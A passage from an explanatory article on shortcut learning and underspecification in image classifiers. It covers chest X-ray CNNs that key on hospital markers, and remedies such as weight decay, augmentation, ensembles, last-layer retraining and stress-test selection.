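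Bayes' rule shows why this failure is structural. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, then

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

In the first row, the odds are 0.099/0.901 = 0.11 at Mount Sinai and about 0.001 at NIH. If two X-rays show the same findings in the lungs, the most accurate predictor therefore gives odds 110 times as high to the one from Mount Sinai. Adding more images from the same two hospitals would not change this. When the rates are equal, the factor is 1, and using the hospital does not make the predictions more accurate.

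Zech and colleagues distinguish the failure from overfitting, because they measured every AUC on patients left out of training and stopped training once accuracy on a separate tuning set stopped improving. The drops in performance of the two networks trained at a single source are harder to classify, because both the patients and the meaning of the label changed between hospitals. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to move. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from written reports also counted pneumonia that the radiologist mentioned only as a possibility.

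Even a network built for one hospital can learn this kind of shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a CNN distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the rate of pneumonia was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

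In several datasets used early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the images of infected patients came from one source and all the others from another, so the source alone revealed the diagnosis, whereas the hospital in the pneumonia study was only a clue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type from 408 X-rays of infected patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. They built a second dataset, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, from 1,596 X-rays of infected patients and 96,270 others, all from hospitals in the region of Valencia.

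CNNs trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Valencia images. Those trained on the Valencia images scored 0.995 there and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so on the other dataset, the networks trained on the first dataset lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on the Valencia images lost 60%. The Valencia images also allowed shortcuts, probably because their two groups of X-rays came from different periods and only partly from the same hospitals.

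DeGrave and colleagues looked for the shortcuts by making saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. They also trained generative networks to make an X-ray of an uninfected patient look like one of an infected patient, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also frequently altered the markers and the brightness of the borders.

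The third method, editing the images by hand, gives the clearest evidence that the networks used these features. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray of an infected patient and one of an uninfected patient, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely or never had as large an effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

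A test at a new hospital can miss some of these shortcuts. The networks could recognize a patient's sex equally well in both datasets, and the positions of infected and uninfected patients differed in a similar way in both. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts that also worked in Valencia. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing has to be combined with an examination of the features a network uses.

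The COVID-19 failure is structural if the lungs in the X-rays don't show enough to label every image. An infected patient can have a normal X-ray, and then only the source of the image can indicate the label. If the data contain many such patients, the most accurate predictor must use the source. But published X-rays tend to show clear signs of disease. If the lungs were enough to label every image, networks could reach the same accuracy with or without the shortcut, and the problem would be underspecified. The simplicity bias described earlier would still push most runs towards using the markers. The failure may well be partly structural and partly due to underspecification.

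### One network or many

A large drop in performance at a new hospital does not by itself show underspecification. If three identically trained networks each have an AUC of 0.93 at the original hospitals, all three might score 0.82 at a new one, which would point to a structural failure or a bias shared by all the runs. They might instead score 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74, which would show that the original data had not determined how well the networks would transfer. The average is 0.82 in both cases, and anyone who tested only the second network would see the same fall from 0.93 to 0.82. Zech and colleagues observed almost exactly this fall in their network trained on both sources, but they did not report results for identically trained copies.

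DeGrave and colleagues trained several copies. Among those trained on the first dataset, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.006 on images from the original sources and 0.04 on the Valencia images. The copies differed in their training images as well as their seeds, because they randomly divided nearly every part of the data again for each copy. The larger spread on the Valencia images is therefore consistent with underspecification but doesn't establish it. To isolate the effect of the seed, they would have had to keep the training images fixed. The spread may also be smaller on the original sources because an AUC close to 1 leaves little room for variation.

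DeGrave points out in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers often published instructions for building a COVID-19 network but not the trained network itself, and that the same instructions can produce different networks because training involves chance. An audit of a rebuilt copy therefore tests the procedure rather than the original network, which might have behaved differently.

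Accuracy can also fall within a single institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from its original dataset and 0.67 on 5,893 patients from a second dataset at the same institution. The second dataset ran eleven months longer, to January 2022, so the patients or the disease may have changed. To investigate the drop, Shenouda and colleagues also redrew the training set 200 times from the original data. This measures how much the result depends on the sample of patients, which is relevant to overfitting. Changing the random seed while keeping the same patients would test for underspecification.

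Reporting standards already address part of the problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite medical AI standards, published between 2015 and 2020, that require tests on data that differ from the training data. They also cite guidance that calls for testing and monitoring in conditions that match the intended use. Testing a trained network at an outside hospital can reveal a structural failure, and it measures how that network performs there. But if the developer retrains the network with another seed, the result may not hold for the new copy, even if both copies score the same at the original hospitals. Lockfisch and colleagues ask whether the European Union's AI Act already covers such arbitrary differences, and whether patients can give informed consent to a diagnosis that would have been different with another, equally accurate copy. They leave both questions to legal and ethical experts.

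## What reduces overfitting and what reduces underspecification

A developer whose network fails at a new hospital can collect more images, penalize large weights, combine several networks or choose among them. The example with two inputs that always agree in training allows a quick comparison, because underspecification is its only fault. The label equals x₁, and x₂ becomes independent of x₁ in use. Suppose an unlucky run has learned weights of 0.1 and 0.9:

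| Remedy | What it adds | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.62 |
| A million more examples | Data of the same kind | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.62 |
| A very small penalty on squared weights | A penalty | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The average of many runs | More runs on the same data | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One labelled example in which x₁ and x₂ differ | Data of a new kind | 1, 0 | 0 |
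| Random changes to x₂ during training | A stated requirement | 1, 0 | 0 |

The penalty and the average remove the effect of bad luck, but the model still relies on x₂ for half of its prediction. More data of the same kind works well against overfitting because the error from fitting noise shrinks as σ²p/n. Penalties also help reduce overfitting.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds (c/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so every training step also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero. In linear regression, with half the average squared error as the loss, the weight along principal direction j ends at a fraction

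λⱼ / (λⱼ + c)

of its least-squares value. With c = 0.1, that is 91% for a direction with λ = 1 and 9% for one with λ = 0.01. Early stopping has a similar effect, since 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 cover 99% and 5% of the distance in the same two directions. Both methods hold back the directions in which the inputs vary least, where noise affects the estimates most.

The benefit depends on the strength of the signal. Take 20 uncorrelated inputs of variance one, 100 examples and noise variance 1, so that fitting the noise adds about 0.2 to the error. If a penalty multiplies every weight by s, the excess error becomes

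0.2s² + (1 − s)²S

where S is the sum of the squared true weights. When S = 0.2, halving the weights cuts the excess from 0.2 to 0.1. When S = 5, the best choice is s = 0.96, which only cuts it to 0.19.

Weight decay can limit memorization in CNNs. For example, it stopped Zhang and colleagues' small AlexNet from fitting random labels. The clearest gain from early stopping came in adversarial training, where it would have lowered the robust test error of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about 8 percentage points.

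Neither method shows which of two equally predictive features will still work elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* tested penalties on images made of four tiles (a digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle). In training, each tile alone determined the label, but in each of four test sets, only one tile kept its relation to the label. Ordinary dense networks averaged 62.5%, the score of a network that read the digit perfectly and guessed on the other three tests. A penalty on the size of the network's gradients raised the average to 63.8%, and randomly hiding parts of the input raised it to 64.1%.

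Early stopping can increase reliance on a shortcut, as in the 90/10 puzzle of Nagarajan and colleagues, where the shortcut mattered less the longer training ran. The last layers that Teney, Oh and colleagues trained on tumour slides instead relied more on a shortcut as training continued.

### Augmentation as a stated requirement

Data augmentation reduces overfitting by changing the pixels of each training photograph in every pass, so the network can't rely on their exact values. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiments, it improved accuracy about as much as training on five times as many photographs.

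The altered copies are not independent draws from the training distribution, however. Their extra information comes from the engineer, who asserts that the alteration leaves the label unchanged. In a linear model, let δ be a random alteration with mean zero and covariance C, independent of the image and its label. Then

E[(y − wᵀ(x + δ))²] = E[(y − wᵀx)²] + wᵀCw

so augmentation amounts to a penalty on chosen directions. Ordinary weight decay penalizes all directions equally. If the engineer alters only x₂, with variance τ², the extra term is τ²w₂². Among the solutions with w₁ + w₂ = 1, only the weights (1, 0) then have zero training loss. The augmentation has removed every other solution from the near-optimal set.

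A false requirement does harm in the same way. For example, rotating handwritten digits by half a turn would teach a network that 6 and 9 are the same. *Predicting is not Understanding* points out that colour or texture may deserve priority over shape for traffic signs and medical images, although shape deserves priority for many photographs.

Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the original textures, is a large-scale example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compare ResNet-50s trained with and without these images. All figures are percentages:

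| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, ImageNet-R | Accuracy, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Stylized | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |

Training only on stylized images made the network rely on shape but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is useful, by almost 16 points. Training on the mixture lowered that accuracy by 1.4 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 6. Increasing shape bias is therefore different from increasing robustness.

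### Averaging an ensemble

For squared error, an exact formula gives the benefit of a deep ensemble. If its K networks make predictions f₁, …, f_K with average f̄, then on every input

average of (fₖ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fₖ − f̄)²

The ensemble removes the last term, the spread between runs. Two runs with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have errors of 0.02 and 1.62 after the shift, an average of 0.82. Their ensemble has an error of 0.5, which is lower than the average but much higher than the better run's error. An ensemble also reduces overfitting to the extent that the runs fit the noise differently, so it does not help with a wrong label that every run fits in the same way.

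Disagreement between training runs can help identify unreliable predictions. D'Amour and colleagues cite evidence that deep ensembles are good at detecting images from outside the training distribution and at lowering the confidence of predictions on them. A clinic could refer such images to a doctor. But this method fails when every run has learned the same shortcut, because the runs then tend to make the same mistakes.

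Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this case with a version of Waterbirds in which every training image showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. An ensemble of two networks labelled only 34.8% of images correctly in its worst group. Using a few labels to choose the better of the two networks raised this only to 36.0%, because both had the same fault.

### Training networks to disagree

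Lee and colleagues therefore make the candidates differ on purpose. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one network with two or more final layers, called heads, so that each head fits the labels of the training images.
2. At the same time, show the network unlabelled images from the place where it will be used, and penalize any statistical dependence between the heads' predictions on them.
3. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, obtain labels for a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

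The penalty is the mutual information between the labels a and b that two heads give:

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b)) ]

If each head labels half the images "cow" and the other half "camel", their mutual information I is 0.69 when they always agree, 0 when they are independent, and 0.69 again when they always disagree. If training only rewarded disagreement, one head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite labels. The penalty on mutual information rules this out. A further term keeps the share of each label plausible, since a head could otherwise bring I to 0 by labelling every unlabelled image "cow".

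With two heads, the method raised worst-group accuracy on the altered Waterbirds to 82.4%. Using four labels from the new setting, it beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On images that pair a digit with a car or truck, where simplicity bias makes ordinarily trained networks rely on the digit, the method exceeded 75% accuracy, while three others did no better than guessing. On Camelyon17, the tumour slides from several hospitals, it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best rival that also used unlabelled slides.

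The method performed much worse on hair colour in CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while another method reached 81.1% with settings tuned on labelled groups and 40.6% without that tuning. It also requires unlabelled images in which the competing features do not appear together, such as cows on sand, and more than one way to fit the training labels. If the failure is structural, no equally accurate head can avoid the shortcut.

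*Predicting is not Understanding* trains networks to respond to different pixels. It penalizes a pair of networks by the squared cosine of the angle between their input gradients, which are the slopes of each output with respect to the pixels. With this penalty alone, the networks satisfied it by relying on different isolated pixels of the same digit, so the method also pushes the gradients towards directions in which natural images vary. On the four-tile images, eight networks trained this way averaged 76.2%. Further training and combining their features raised the average to 85.4%, close to the 85.5% reached by networks trained on the same kind of data as each test. These scores use the best network for each test, so they show that good solutions exist, but not how an engineer would recognize them.

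Researchers have since applied a similar idea to test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network in use with the unlabelled images it receives. The usual approach adjusts only the normalization layers, which rescale the outputs of other layers, to lower the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p ln p, and so make them more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method with five seeds on images with zoom blur. The final entropies ranged only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so low entropy evidently doesn't determine how accurate the adapted network is.

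Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalization layers at once, push them apart and average their predictions. When images arrived one at a time, a ResNet-50's average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption rose from 44.4% to 46.9%. Almost two-thirds of this gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 35.1% to 58.9%. For a vision transformer, the best version gained 2.8 points, but simply averaging separately adapted copies gained 1.6. The method uses no new labels but assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct.

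### Changing only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may also have learned to recognize the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Accuracy in the worst group was 73.8% on ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the background was replaced with plain grey. Even when the background always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 94% on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4% on ordinary images.

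They therefore keep all the earlier layers, discard the last one and train a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to a logistic regression on the network's features, so it takes very little computation. With a few hundred images or fewer per group and many features, overfitting becomes a danger, and they counter it with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They also average ten regressions on different balanced subsets. The table compares the results with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst group:

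| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New last layer | Validation images | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data. Retraining the last layer lowered them by about four points, so the retrained networks are not simply better members of the same near-optimal set. Part of the drop may come from giving up a shortcut that helps on the training distribution, as in a structural failure, and part from fitting the last layer to so few images.

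To retrain the last layer on a balanced set, someone has to know which shortcut to look for and label the groups accordingly. The new information comes from those labels and from the images that break the usual pairing. Kirichenko and colleagues cite later work by Qiu and others that avoids the need for a balanced set by giving more weight to held-out images with a high loss. The earlier layers must also have learned the right feature. When the digits always matched the vehicles in the training images, a new last layer could not identify the vehicles well, but it could when they matched in 99% or 95% of the images.

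A person can also supply the missing requirement by inspecting the network. Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with learned examples, such as a particular bird's beak, and weighting the similarities in the last layer. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, fix the earlier layers and prototypes and approximate the set of near-optimal last layers by

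{ w : L* + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) ≤ θ }

where w* is the best last layer, L* its loss, H the matrix of second derivatives and θ the highest loss allowed. This set is an ellipsoid. Removing prototype j means setting its weight to zero, which raises the loss by at least

(wⱼ*)² / (2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

The software can immediately show the user whether removing a prototype would raise the loss above the limit. For two prototypes with weights of 1 and unit curvature, removing one raises the loss by 0.5 if they are unrelated, but by only 0.01 if their correlation is 0.99, because the other's weight can be increased to compensate.

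In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species and asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused on a square. On average, each participant removed 81 prototypes in about 34 minutes, including only 2 minutes of computing time. Validation accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the removed prototypes' weights were set to zero without adjusting the other weights.

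In a network trained on photographs of skin lesions, the researchers cut the number of prototypes from 21 to 12, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned against removing one more suspicious prototype, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. The warning applies only to networks with the same earlier layers, so a network with different earlier layers might be accurate without that prototype.

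### Selection by stress test

The simplest use of a stress test is to train many copies of a network and keep the one that scores best on the test. The possible gain depends on how much the copies' scores differ, so selection doesn't help if all the copies fail equally. The best of 50 normally distributed scores is typically 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. For the ResNet-50s of D'Amour and colleagues, that is about 5.4 points on severely pixelated images but less than half a point on ObjectNet.

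Choosing the network with the best stress-test score can also overfit the stress test, just as choosing the best coin-flipping classifier meant choosing the luckiest. If 50 equally good networks each have an independent 20% chance of mislabelling any image, the one that scores highest on a stress test of 200 images will score about 6.4 points above average, but this advantage disappears on new images. A larger stress test reduces the effect.

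Even a very large stress test may measure the wrong requirement. *Predicting is not Understanding* used the features of a CNN for Camelyon17 to train several last layers that differed from one another. The best one reached 82.5% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. But the networks that did best at the validation hospital were typically not the best at the test hospital, although neither hospital had supplied training images.

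Labelling 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, largely solved the problem. Accuracy on this sample correlated with accuracy on the hospital's other images at 0.9987. Such a high correlation is easier to reach when the candidate models differ as widely as these did, but the result suggests that collecting a few labels where the model will be used is better than devising a more elaborate test elsewhere.

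### Why the available data cannot settle the choice

Suppose that predictors h₁ and h₂ give the same label to every labelled image, and that one of them is right about all images. One might recognize cows by shape and the other by grass. The labelled data would be exactly the same whichever was right, so Bayes' rule gives

P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data) = P(h₁) / P(h₂)

The data leave the odds where they started. Any procedure that uses only these data must behave in the same way in both cases. Wherever h₁ and h₂ disagree on a new image, its answer will be wrong in at least one of the cases. For whatever predictor h it returns, therefore,

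error of h if h₁ is right + error of h if h₂ is right ≥ share of new images on which h₁ and h₂ disagree

If h₁ and h₂ disagree on half the new images, any classifier must have an error of at least 25% either when h₁ is right or when h₂ is right. A better optimizer or a larger ensemble can't avoid this. Unlabelled images can reveal where h₁ and h₂ disagree, as in the method of Lee and colleagues, but not which is right. Reliable improvement requires another assumption or new information, such as a label for a cow on sand.

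Epidemiologists already work this way. D'Amour and colleagues mention medical evidence on how long infections last, data on contact patterns that help to estimate transmission, and direct tests of the models' forecasts.

### Whether inductive bias or pretraining can fill the gap

Every learner favours some hypotheses from the start, and a good inductive bias might favour h₁ so strongly that the missing evidence hardly matters. Weight sharing is an assumption of this kind that works well for photographs. But the same data can't confirm that the bias is right. For example, a preference for simple functions helps a network avoid fitting noise, but it also leads the network to classify images by the digit instead of the vehicle.

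Genetic risk scores provide a test of such a preference. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. Choosing the representatives by a standard rule worked slightly better than choosing them at random on British test data, but no better on people classed as non-British. Across all the scores, accuracy in the two populations had a rank correlation of only 0.135.

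Pretraining on a large collection of images is a stronger remedy because it adds information as well as a bias. The collection may contain cows on beaches even if the engineer's own data do not. The pretrained BiT networks were nearly three times as accurate on severely pixelated images as the ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, but they were also much larger, so pretraining may not explain the whole gain. Accuracy varied less between BiT runs than between ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images, but more on ObjectNet and on images with altered contrast.

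Pretraining can supply a useful feature without ensuring that the final network relies on it. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet. The networks' features distinguished the birds well, but the fine-tuned networks still gave too much weight to the background.

Much larger systems have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 misleading correlations and found that even the best models often relied on them. These models are not CNNs, and the study doesn't measure how much pretraining helped them. Fine-tuning on synthetic counterexamples helped with correlations that were not in the fine-tuning data, but it lowered overall performance, which suggests that some of the shortcuts had been helping the models answer ordinary questions.
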